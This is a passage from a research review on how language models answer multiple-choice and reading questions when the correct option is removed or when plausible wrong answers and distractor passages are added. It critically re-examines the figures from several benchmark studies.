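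Luck also inflates the number of corrected answers. LLaMA was wrong or gave no answer on about 4,100 questions, and guessing blindly among four options would have got roughly 1,000 of those right. Its 1,340 corrections are therefore weak evidence that it recognised the answers.

Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, guarded against luck by asking each multiple-choice question four times, with the options in a different order each time. The questions were about facts such as a person's country of citizenship or the language of a film. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right option in at least three of the four orders on 60% of the questions it had answered wrongly in its own words. The figure was 54% for Qwen2.5-7B and 52% for Gemma-2-9B.

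Llama-3.2-1B, the smallest model, passed this test on only 6% of questions. Guessing blindly would pass it on 13 questions in 256, or about 5%, so the model may have recognised almost none of the right answers.

Like other tests that reorder the options, this one is less effective at detecting models that answer by elimination. A model that rules out two options and always picks the same one of the remaining two would pass on half the questions, which is close to the pass rates of the three larger models.

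Rana's measurements of the models' internal states make it unlikely that the options helped purely by letting the models eliminate wrong answers. For each possible answer, Rana averaged a model's internal state over many questions to which it gave that answer. Rana then checked which averages were closest to the model's state as it answered a new question in its own words, before it had seen any options. On questions where the options later helped, the average for the right answer typically ranked first or second among the 10 to 24 candidates, compared with between fourth and eighth on the other wrongly answered questions. The options therefore often helped a model choose an answer that had already been a close runner-up.

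### Recognition and recall

Psychologists distinguish recall (producing an answer unaided) from recognition (picking it out when it is shown). Davidson and colleagues found that models can often recognise a fact that they cannot state. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, studied this in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. For example, the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The direct question asks where Oasis first played, and the reverse question asks which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk.

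The researchers first tested whether a model had stored each fact. They showed it the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. The fact counted as stored if the model was right in more than half of eight attempts at either task. The test for recall was stricter. Without the passage, the model had to answer two direct and two reverse questions in its own words, and be right more than half the time on all four.

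GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but failed to recall 25% to 33% of them when they answered without step-by-step reasoning. Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as stored if the model succeeds once but counts as recalled only if the model never fails. For example, a model that could name the club but not the band would fail at recall.

The results for reverse questions avoid this problem because they compare the two directions under the same rules. When models had to answer in their own words, they did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones. This gap disappeared when the same questions came with the right answer and three plausible distractors of the same kind. A multiple-choice test would have missed this weakness, however good its distractors. Plausible distractors can prevent a model from answering by elimination, but the right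 answer is still among the options, so the model doesn't have to come up with it.

With reasoning, models recalled 40% to 65% of the facts that they had stored but could not produce directly. Reasoning was off or minimal in the pooling study, so some of the credit given to elimination there may also reflect knowledge that the models had but could not recall immediately.

### When models agree on a wrong option

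If a distractor is plausible, different models should choose it. Haj Ahmed and Grissom (2026) looked for this in *ADAGE*, using questions about proverbs. Each question describes an everyday situation in Arabic, Amharic or Japanese and asks which of four proverbs fits it. One distractor shares the right proverb's theme, another has a different theme but a similar meaning according to a language model, and the third comes from a randomly chosen theme.

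One Japanese question describes a mathematics teacher who checks exam papers twice for misprints before handing them out. The correct proverb advises tapping a stone bridge before crossing it. Seven models answered wrongly, and four of them picked the distractor with a similar meaning, a proverb that values experience over a tortoise's shell.

Haj Ahmed and Grissom tested 14 open models with up to 35 billion parameters. For each question, they calculated the share of wrong answers that went to the most popular distractor. This share averaged 0.652 in Arabic, 0.616 in Japanese and 0.527 in Amharic. They compare these figures with 0.33, the share each distractor would get if errors were spread evenly.

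That baseline is too low, because the most popular distractor nearly always gets more than a third of the errors by chance. If seven models are wrong, for example, at least three must choose the same one of the three distractors, which is 43% of the errors. If ten models chose among three distractors at random, the most popular one would get 49% of the choices on average, and its share would be higher with fewer wrong models. The accuracies that Haj Ahmed and Grissom report show how many models were wrong on an average question, which gives a fairer baseline for each language.

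| Language | Share on the most popular distractor | Average number of models wrong | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.652 | 6.4 | about 0.53 |
| Japanese | 0.616 | 4.4 | about 0.58 |
| Amharic | 0.527 | 9.8 | about 0.49 |

These baselines are slightly low because the number of wrong models varies from question to question. The models clearly agree on wrong answers in Arabic, though much less than a comparison with 0.33 suggests. In Japanese, which had only 100 questions, the agreement may be no more than chance. In Amharic, even some large models strongly favoured certain positions on the list, so they could agree without being misled by the same proverb.

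The types of distractor that models chose support the Arabic result. In Arabic, the distractor with a similar meaning drew 34.4% of the errors, the one with the same theme 31.2%, and the random one 26.9%. For Gemma 3 27B, the best model on these questions, the gap between the similar and random distractors was 16.2 percentage points, about twice the overall gap. The errors of Gemma 3 270M, the smallest model, were spread evenly over the three types. It chose option D 89.6% of the time, so its errors are not evidence of which proverbs were plausible.

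## Removing the right answer from the options

If a tester removes Washington from the options in a question about the American capital, a model that has learned the answer should reject New York, Chicago and Los Angeles, while one that only picks the least wrong option will probably choose New York. The table shows how the main designs would change this question.

| Design | Options for the capital question | Correct response |
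|---|---|---|
| Ordinary question | Washington, New York, Chicago, Los Angeles | Washington |
| Replace the key | None of the others, New York, Chicago, Los Angeles | None of the others |
| Replace a random option | One of the four cities becomes "None of the above" | Washington if it is still there, otherwise "None of the above" |
| Delete the key, offer no way out | New York, Chicago | Object, or answer "Washington" anyway |
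| Delete the key, allow the model to decline | New York, Chicago, Los Angeles | Decline |
| Delete the key from a pool | The three wrong cities and the options of other questions | Write "none" for this question |

If "none of the others" always replaces the correct option, a model that picks it every time gets full marks, just as a model that always answers "No" gets a perfect QARA score. Replacing a random option prevents this, because "none" is then right only a quarter of the time on four-option questions. Choosing "none" correctly also doesn't require knowing the right answer. For example, a person can rule out New York, Chicago and Los Angeles as the US capital without knowing that it is Washington.

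### How far accuracy falls

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, replaced the correct answer with "None of the above" in questions from MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge. They tested 28 models, all now old, with 1 to 671 billion parameters. Average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 35.0%. DeepSeek-V3 scored highest on the changed questions, at 65.7%, down from 90.8% on the originals. The fall from 63.2% to 28.5% mentioned in the paper's conclusion is for one small model, LLaMA 3 8B, before the researchers trained it to handle such questions.

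People find these questions harder too. In an experiment that Tam and colleagues cite, students' average score fell from 61.4% to 41.8% when "none of the above" was the right answer.

Removing the right answer doesn't work for some questions, because another option then becomes reasonable. One MMLU question asks for the name of an unborn vertebrate that has developed the basic structure of its kind. The correct answer is "a fetus", but without that option, "an embryo" is a reasonable answer. Tam and colleagues tried to leave out such questions, but they relied mainly on GPT-4o to find them, and its judgment matched a human's on only 72.4% of a sample of 200.

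The losses varied by subject. Models lost 66% of their original accuracy in business ethics but only 18% in college mathematics. Tam and colleagues point out that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and see that it is missing, whereas in ethics it has to compare the options. Ethics questions are also more likely to have a second-best option that becomes defensible once the correct answer is removed, which may partly explain the difference.

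Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *WiCkeD*, replaced a random option instead. They didn't change questions that had a defensible second-best option, which made up about 20% of the MMLU-type questions. Across several benchmarks, the average accuracy of 18 open models fell by 12.2 percentage points, from 70.8% to 58.5%. Most questions in WiCkeD keep their original correct answer, so this loss isn't directly comparable to the much larger fall of 39 points in the study by Tam and colleagues. If all the questions had four options and accuracy changed only on the quarter that lost their original correct answer, an overall loss of 12.2 points would mean a loss of about 49 points on those questions.

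### Memory or reasoning

*None of the Others* treats the fall in accuracy as a sign of memorisation. It argues that a model can link "Washington" to a question it has seen before, but "None of the other answers" has no connection with the question, so the model has to reject each of the other options to choose it.

If memorization causes the drop, models should lose more accuracy on questions they are likely to have seen in training. The researchers compared MMLU, which is public, with a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been published. Sixteen models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on MMLU and 50% on the private exam. The larger loss on MMLU fits this explanation, but the tests also differ in subjects and difficulty.

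The researchers also expected larger losses in a test's original language than in translation, since models are less likely to have seen the translations. They report this pattern as a sign of memorisation, but their average losses were larger in translation. The loss on MMLU was 56.9% in the original English and 58.4% in Spanish. On the private exam, it was 49.8% in the original Spanish and 50.2% in English.

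The percentage loss is also a poor way to compare models. On MMLU, Llama-2-7B lost 27.5% of its accuracy and GPT-4o lost 31%. But Llama-2-7B fell from 40% to 29%, close to random guessing, while GPT-4o fell from 84% to 58%. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the smallest loss of all, 10% on the English version of the private exam, and the paper concludes that it is more robust than OpenAI's o3-mini, which lost 16% on the same questions. But o3-mini still answered 77% of the changed questions correctly, while DeepSeek-R1-70B fell from 60% to 54%.

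### Questions the model can already answer

A model may choose a wrong option simply because it does not know the right answer. To rule this out, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, kept only the MMLU questions that a model answered correctly in every order of the options. When they replaced the correct option with "None of the above", GPT-4o chose the replacement 60.3% of the time and LLaMA 3 70B only 22.6%.

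Wang and colleagues also asked about each option separately. Both models accepted more than 95% of the right answers, but GPT-4o rejected only 73% of the wrong ones and LLaMA 3 70B only 42%. They conclude that a model may choose the "least incorrect" option without treating it as the only correct one. This would explain how a model can choose the right answer in every ordering of the options and still fail when that answer is removed.

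One of the supporting measurements is weaker than it looks. For four open models, average confidence in the most tempting wrong option was 84% to 99% of average confidence in the right one. But both averages include only options the model had called correct, so it is not surprising that they are close.

Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, applied the same idea to newer models and to mathematics. They removed the correct answer from ten-option MMLU-Pro questions and told the models to answer "ABSTAIN" if none of the choices was correct. They also told the models that a correct answer would earn 4 points, a wrong one would lose 1 and abstaining would score 0. The last column below covers only questions that the model had answered correctly in all three attempts when the correct answer was among the options.

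| Model | Accuracy with the key | Wrong option chosen on solved questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 97.5% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 95.3% | 27.6% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 45.5% |

Two of GPT-5-mini's answers show that it knew how to solve the problems even though it chose wrong options. One question asks for the sum of an infinite series, and the correct option is 1.581. With that option removed, the model still calculated 1.58198, then chose 1.618 as the closest option. The other asks how many vertices a graph needs before it must contain either three vertices all joined to one another or two that are not joined. GPT-5-mini correctly found 3, but 3 was not an option, so it chose 6, reasoning that this must be the intended answer because it is the answer to a better-known problem.

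Kim and Jung first removed 119 of the 1,237 questions because the key was wrong or another option could also be right. For example, one question asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots. Its key is "1:04", but "15:60" is also an option. Before this filtering, GPT-5 appeared to fail on 13.5% of the questions it had solved, and about a quarter of these apparent failures were due to flawed questions.

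### Obeying the instruction to choose

A model that can answer a question correctly may still pick a wrong option because the prompt requires it to pick one. Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, that's not an option*, tested this with addition problems such as 0 + 0, offering only wrong sums such as 1 and 4. Every prompt instructed the model to reply with only A or B. One version included a hint that the answer might not be listed, another gave no hint, and a third required the model to choose even if both options were wrong.

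The table gives the share of questions on which the model objected or gave the right sum. The last column gives the model's accuracy when one of the two options was right.

| Model | Warned | No hint | Told to choose anyway | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.9% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99% | 0.1% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 100% | 42.5% | 91.5% | 94.5% |
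| Qwen2-Math-7B, base | 100% | 99% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B, aligned | 53% | 16% | 16% | 89.1% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, base | 99% | 92% | 94.5% | 100% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, instruction-tuned | 30% | 12% | 42.5% | 86.4% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B, aligned | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the clearest case of obedience. It was able to detect that both sums were wrong, since it rejected them 99% of the time after a warning, but it almost never did so without one. In another test, Góral and colleagues replaced the sums with unrelated nouns such as "chair" and "apple". GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one every time, although neither option was plausible.

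Base models are trained only to continue text. Aligned models are also trained on human preferences, which Góral and colleagues suspect makes them too compliant. The Qwen results fit this explanation, but the aligned DeepSeekMath did better than both earlier versions. The scoring may also favour base models, which have had little training in following instructions. A base model gets full credit if it ignores the instruction to reply with a letter and writes the correct sum instead.

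Fifty people took a similar test with 27 ordinary questions and three that had no right answer. On average, they spotted 2.02 of the three, and 14 people spotted none. Góral and colleagues say that over 80% struggled, but these figures imply that at least 29 of the 50 people spotted all three.

Telling newer models explicitly when to abstain also helps. When Kim and Jung's prompt only gave the scoring rule and said that abstaining was allowed, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2% of the questions it had solved. Telling it to abstain if no choice was correct reduced this to 9.1%. For GPT-5-mini, the figure fell from 23.5% to 12.8%.

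Choosing a wrong option could still be sensible if the model suspects a misprint. With a penalty of L points for a wrong answer and 4 points for a right one, a guess pays off on average if its chance p of counting as right satisfies

4p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L/(4 + L).

The threshold is 11% for a penalty of half a point, 20% for one point and 33% for two. If models took this chance into account, they should abstain more often when the penalty is larger. Kim and Jung tried all three penalties, and the share of wrong choices changed by less than two percentage points for every model, so the size of the penalty seems to have had little effect on the models' decisions.

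### Avoiding the word "none"

"None of the above" is seldom the right answer in ordinary tests, and *None of the Others* suggests that models may have learned to avoid it. *When No Answer Is Correct* (2026) provides some support for this from questions about videos. Six models gave "None of the above" almost no probability even when it was right. But when the researchers removed the right answer without offering "none", the models were still nearly as confident in the wrong option they chose, and avoidance of the phrase cannot explain that confidence.

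Tam and colleagues tested the effect of "None of the above" more directly by replacing a wrong answer with it and keeping the right answer on the list. Average accuracy fell from 73.8% to 67.4%. A model that avoids "None of the above" should find these questions slightly easier, because it has one fewer wrong answer to consider, so many models probably chose "None of the above" even though the right answer was listed.

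The wording of the correct option affects accuracy. LLaMA 8B was right 32.3% of the time when that option was "None of the above" but only 13.4% when it was "Answer not found". GPT-4o-mini's accuracy ranged from 37.6% to 49.4% across four wordings. All these figures are far below the models' ordinary accuracy.

*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) provides the best evidence that models don't simply avoid "none of the above". It kept that phrase but changed the wrong options. When the other options came from unrelated questions, the models chose "none of the above" on 93% to 100% of the lists. With a question's own distractors, they chose it on 79% to 88% of lists from HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, but on only 7% to 37% of lists based on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The plausibility of the distractors must therefore have caused most of the failures.

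Training can make a model choose "none" more often without making it much better at telling when "none" is right. Tam and colleagues trained LLaMA 3 8B on questions where "none" was sometimes the right answer and sometimes a wrong one, rewarding correct responses over incorrect ones.

| Test and position of "none" | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, "none" is the key | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| MMLU, "none" is a distractor | 64.1% | 54.7% |
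| GPQA, "none" is the key | 18.2% | 38.9% |
| GPQA, "none" is a distractor | 39.0% | 30.0% |

On MMLU, accuracy rose 29 points on the questions where "none" was right and fell 9 points on those where it was wrong. Averaged over both kinds, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 56.2%. On GPQA, a harder science test that was not part of the training, the average rose from 28.6% to 34.5%.

### Removing answers from a pool

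Eltahir and colleagues also removed the right answers to two of the five questions in each QuALITY group from the pool of options. They told the models to write "none" for any question whose right answer was missing. The *false-answer rate* is the share of these questions that a model answers anyway. A model makes a wrongful refusal when it writes "none" even though the right answer is still in the pool.

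For comparison, the researchers asked the same questions one at a time, either listing "none of these" as an option or only telling the model that it could reply "none".

| Model | False answers, pool | False answers, instruction only | False answers, "none" printed | Wrongful refusals, pool | Wrongful refusals, "none" printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.167 | 0.120 | 0.103 | 0.203 | 0.180 |
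| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.278 | 0.173 | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.270 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.698 | 0.300 | 0.242 | 0.046 | 0.164 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.677 | 0.497 | 0.337 | 0.084 | 0.139 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.877 | 0.572 | 0.440 | 0.026 | 0.131 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.945 | 0.930 | 0.380 | 0.032 | 0.268 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.993 | 0.777 | 0.522 | 0.000 | 0.109 |

Across all eleven models, false-answer rates ranged from 0.17 to 1.00 in the pool and from 0.10 to 0.56 with a printed "none". Wrongful refusals rose for every model except Gemini 3.8 Flash. Part of the difference comes from the pool, which contains plausible answers from the other questions. The instruction-only version is a fairer comparison because it also asks one question at a time. Compared with that version, printing "none" still reduced false answers for every model, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models avoid the phrase.

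The printed option made models more willing to decline and also better at telling missing answers from available ones. This ability is measured by d′, with a correct "none" counted as a hit and a wrongful refusal as a false alarm. For Gemma 4 26B, d′ was 0.92 in the pool and 1.51 with the printed option. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, it rose only from 1.65 to 1.79, and most of the change was a greater willingness to decline.

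Lack of knowledge cannot explain the highest false-answer rates. With the full pool, Qwen3-32B answered 69% of the questions correctly, but it declined fewer than 1% of those whose answers had been removed. Models with similar accuracy can also differ widely in how often they give false answers. Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both scored about 75% on the questions that still had an answer, but their false-answer rates were 0.28 and 0.70.

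Even the strongest model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did worse in harder subjects. Its false-answer rate was 0.31 on MMLU-Pro, 0.38 on GPQA and 0.54 on medical questions with images.

### Whether reasoning helps

Eltahir and colleagues turned reasoning off or kept it to a minimum, so their results may overstate how often models would answer such questions in normal use. Kim and Jung compared written reasoning with immediate answers. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had to answer at once, it chose a wrong option on 69.5% of the questions it had solved, but on 13.6% when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-5-mini's rate hardly changed (13.4% and 12.8%), perhaps because the model reasons before answering even when the prompt forbids an explanation.

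In WiCkeD, step-by-step reasoning barely reduced the average loss on the MMLU-type tests, from 5.6 points to 5.2. But two small models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning lost 2.0 and 2.5 points when they reasoned. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B lost 14.6 points and the instruction-tuned version lost 1.7, so reasoning seems to help mainly models that have learned to use it.

Kim and Jung's study ran the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models at low reasoning effort and Claude Sonnet 5 at medium, so more reasoning might reduce their errors further. Mathematics is also a favourable subject, because a model can work out the answer before it uses the options. On 340 questions from a wider range of MMLU subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option on 42.2% of those it had solved three times, compared with 12.8% in mathematics.

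## Placing wrong answers in the text a model reads

When a tester adds a wrong answer to a passage, the passage usually still contains the right answer, but the model has no list of options to compare. An early test of this kind used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions whose answers are phrases in Wikipedia paragraphs. By 2017 the best system scored 84.7% on SQuAD, not far below the 91.2% that people scored. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) doubted that the systems understood what they read. They tested this by adding to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it.

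### AddSent

One question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?", and the answer given in the paragraph is John Elway. AddSent, the main method, makes a misleading sentence in four steps.

1. A program alters the question. It replaces nouns and adjectives with their opposites, and names and numbers with similar ones. Here 38 became 37, and Super Bowl XXXIII became Champ Bowl XXXIV.
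2. The program picks a false answer of the same type as the right one. It has one ready for each of 26 types, and for a person it uses "Jeff Dean".
3. About 50 grammatical rules turn the altered question and the false answer into a statement.
4. Five crowd workers each correct the statement, and three others throw out any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the right answer.

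The result was "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." A crowd worker presumably added the jersey to make sense of the number. AddSent tries all the remaining versions on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer.

The first step keeps the new sentence from contradicting the right answer. The sentence is about a different game and a different number, so even if it were true, Elway would still be the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. Jia and Liang checked 100 sentences that had misled one of the models. Only one could be read as answering the question, because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic".

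Across sixteen models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct answer, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%. In the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely, 96.6% of the new errors were phrases from the added sentence. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, but this drop exaggerates how easily the sentences misled them, because AddSent keeps the worst result from up to five versions, so a careless slip on any one lowers the score. In a fairer comparison, the researchers added one version at random, and people scored 89.2% while the models averaged 46.6%.

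A second method, AddAny, adds ten words that need not form a sentence. It searches for the words that lower a particular model's score the most, and it cut the average score of the four models to 6.7%. But words chosen against one model lowered the others' scores much less. One set cut its target model's score to 7.6% but left the other three at 54% to 61%. The added words are also gibberish that nobody with partial knowledge would take for an answer, so AddAny reveals little about plausible wrong answers.

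Jia and Liang then retrained one model on paragraphs with AddSent's uncorrected sentences in them.

| Test | Ordinary training | Training with added sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Original paragraphs | 75.8% | 75.1% |
| AddSent | 34.8% | 70.4% |
| AddSentMod | 34.3% | 39.2% |

AddSentMod puts the added sentence at the start of the paragraph instead of the end and uses different false answers, such as Charles Babbage for a person. The retrained model did almost as badly on this test as the original model. It had apparently learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject the earlier false answers, such as Jeff Dean.

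### Plausible answers in SQuAD 2.0

AddSent changes only the paragraph. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which keeps the original paragraphs and adds 53,775 new questions that they do not answer. The correct response to these questions is to decline, as it is for a multiple-choice question whose correct option has been removed. The crowd workers who wrote the questions also had to highlight a plausible wrong answer to each one in the paragraph. For example, one paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whaling and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. A worker asked for the name of the treaty, which the paragraph does not give, and highlighted "Bald Eagle Protection Act" as the wrong answer.

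The best of three systems scored 66.3% on the whole test, compared with 89.5% for people and 48.9% for a system that always declined to answer. When the systems answered an unanswerable question, between 48.6% and 55.0% of their answers exactly matched the highlighted wrong answer, as did 46.4% of people's answers.

So when people answered wrongly, they chose the highlighted phrase nearly as often as the systems did. Choosing it is poor evidence that a reader does not understand the paragraph. That choice may not even show that the phrase is especially tempting, since a short paragraph often contains only a few phrases of the right type. How often a reader gives wrong answers is more informative than which wrong answers it gives.

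Some of the human errors may also have been correct answers. Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of the supposedly unanswerable questions and found that 7 could be answered. On the part of the test they inspected, half of the questions were labelled unanswerable and people lost 11 points in total, so at most 22% of the questions with that label were given answers that were marked wrong. If people answered the 7% that did have an answer, these cases make up about a third or more of those answers. The human score is also a majority vote among about five workers, with ties settled in favour of answering. Before using such questions to judge understanding, a tester has to check how careful readers respond to them.

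### Finding the answer among similar passages

Models now often answer from documents that a search program has retrieved. Some passages may be about something similar to the question without answering it, so the model has to find the passage that does. Others may give a false answer to the question itself, so the model has to decide which passage to believe. AddSent tests only whether a model can find the right passage, because the sentences it adds are about other games, cities and people.

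Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how the surrounding passages affect the difficulty of finding an answer. They put one passage containing the answer among distractors of three kinds. The easy ones repeated filler such as "The grass is green", and the random ones came from arbitrary Wikipedia articles. For the hard ones, they ran a keyword search of Wikipedia for the question and used GPT-4o-mini to remove any passages that contained the answer. They kept the total length fixed and varied the share of hard passages.

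The table gives the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, when it reads 128,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one) made up of hard passages and easy filler. The last column gives the share of the total drop in accuracy that came with the first 10% of hard passages. This share would be 10% if every hard passage lowered accuracy equally.

| Questions | No hard passages | 1% hard | 10% hard | All hard | Loss in first tenth |
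|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 87.0% | 85.5% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 58% |
| TriviaQA | 96.0% | 92.5% | 83.5% | 77.5% | 68% |
| PopQA | 92.0% | 92.5% | 78.5% | 75.0% | 79% |
| HotpotQA | 70.0% | 60.0% | 47.5% | 48.0% | all of it |

The first hard passages added clearly do most of the damage, but the single drop of ink in the title overstates the effect. Each passage has 100 to 150 tokens, so the text holds about a thousand passages, and a tenth is about a hundred. The first ten or so barely lowered this model's scores except on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. A weaker model, Llama-3.2-1B, lost much more, falling from 55.5% to 35.0% on Natural Questions when 1% of the passages were hard. In texts of 4,000 tokens, the larger model lost nothing on Natural Questions when a tenth of the passages were hard and 6.5 points when all of them were.

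Gao and colleagues explain the pattern by *attention*, the weights with which a model draws on different parts of its text. If a share p of the distractors is hard, the attention on the right passage is

1 / [1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c],

where a is the pull that the distractors would have if all were easy, b the pull if all were hard, and c the pull of the rest of the prompt. In the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that look up information, they estimated that a hard token attracts about 340 times as much attention as an easy one. When 10% of the distractors are hard, these therefore take about 97% of the attention that goes to distractors, and adding more changes little. This accounts for the shape of the curve better than for its height. By the same formula, the right passage would also have lost about 97% of its attention at that point, yet the model still answered 72.5% of the Natural Questions correctly.

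The researchers cut a text from 131,000 tokens to 27,000, removing hard passages in one version and random ones in another. Accuracy rose almost equally in both until the text was down to about 47,000 tokens, so most of the gain came from having less text. Removing hard passages had a clear advantage only at the end, when hard passages had fallen to 3% of the distractors.

Distractors can lower a model's accuracy even when the answer appeared in its training data. *NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) tested very small models whose training data is public, using questions whose answers appear in that data. A model with 1.9 billion parameters correctly answered 49.2% of the questions from Natural Questions when given a passage containing the answer. Its accuracy fell to 44.7% with one distractor passage between that passage and the question, and to 37.8% with four. However, it answered only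 22.6% correctly without any passage, so it had not learned most of these facts well enough to recall them.

### Training against noisy contexts

Irrelevant text can lower the scores of models that reason step by step, even though they have more opportunity to notice that it is irrelevant. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models, all from 2025, on eleven datasets that included factual questions, mathematics and tool use. They added a random document, an unrelated chat, or a hard distractor that a language model had written for the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 77.8 without distractors, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated chat and 48.0 with a hard distractor.

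The losses varied widely between tests. With hard distractors, Gemini's score fell from 84.0 to 33.0 on MultihopRAG, which requires combining several documents, but only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics. The paper's averages are harmonic means, which give most weight to the lowest scores. Its largest reported loss, 80.6% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, depends heavily on one tool-use test where the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With arithmetic means, that model's loss would be 45%, and Gemini's would be 29% instead of 38%.

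Models reasoned longer and were right less often as distractors became more similar to the question. A confusing question could cause both, so this does not show that the longer reasoning lowered accuracy.

Lee and colleagues compared several remedies on three open models: a prompt designed for working with long collections of documents, ordinary fine-tuning on worked examples, reinforcement learning that rewards right answers, and their own method, Rationale-Aware Reward (RARE). RARE adds a second reward for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information in the prompt into a marked section during reasoning. A judge model checks that section against a reference. The table gives average scores with hard distractors.

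| Model | No remedy | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Reward for answers | With RARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | 16.7 | 31.5 | 33.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 6.3 | 14.4 | 14.7 | 23.4 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.6 | 42.2 | 27.5 | 42.3 | 44.4 |

For the two smaller models, most of the improvement came from rewarding right answers, and RARE added about two points. The DeepSeek model still scored well below the 32.4 it had reached without distractors. The paper reports that RARE raised Qwen3-4B from 35.7 to 55.5 with random documents, but the second figure seems to be a miscalculation, because the eleven scores behind it have a harmonic mean of 44.6.

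The same procedure produced the hard distractors for training and for the test, though with different questions. Jia and Liang's retrained model also did well on the kind of distractor it had trained on. A test equivalent to AddSentMod would give these models distractors made in some other way.

### True passages about a different question

The closest modern test to AddSent uses only true documents. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 alter a question so that its answer changed, then supplemented a model's search results with documents that answer the altered question. In their example, a model asked to name the official winner of the Best Picture award finds a correct statement about the film that the presenters announced first.

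The researchers tested three models on four sets of questions. Accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average. The table gives the results on XBench, the set of search questions on which accuracy fell most.

| Model | Ordinary search | With added documents | Gave the other question's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 69.3% | 52.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65.0% | 52.7% | 23.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 71.0% | 7.7% |

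The last column includes any cases in which the model would have given that answer anyway, so it is an upper limit on how often the documents caused the answer. Gemini's better result may also be due more to which documents it opened than to how carefully it read them. In a sample of 100 runs per model, the added documents appeared in the search results every time, but Gemini opened one in only 2 runs and Tongyi in 74. On BrowseComp+, another question set, Gemini's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 52.3%, and in at least one case it used the altered question's answer as a clue.

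Telling GPT-5 mini to keep the question's exact conditions in mind and to say what each piece of evidence supports reduced the share of answers taken from the altered question from 20.7% to 14.3%. But accuracy with the added documents rose only from 52.0% to 53.7%, so the model must have mostly replaced those wrong answers with other wrong answers.

### Passages that assert a false answer

Documents that assert a false answer do far more damage. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a model has to work out an answer from scattered business records. In one task, it must identify the supplier that had a valid safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No record names the supplier, but two separate sets of records both lead to Brindle Components. The researchers then add a short trade review that names Orison Fabrication as the supplier. The table covers the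 four models that could solve most of the 100 tasks without the false document.

| Model | Without false document | With false document | Solved tasks that switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |

These models had already solved the tasks they then got wrong, so an inability to use the records doesn't explain their errors. Further tests on GPT-5.4, all of which included the false document, locate the problem more precisely.

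| Change | Tasks solved by GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 100 |
| General instruction to verify evidence | 28 |
| Instructions that distinguish summaries from records | 64 to 67 |
| A true report that states the answer, in place of one set of records | 63 |
| All the records supplied, with no searching | 91 |

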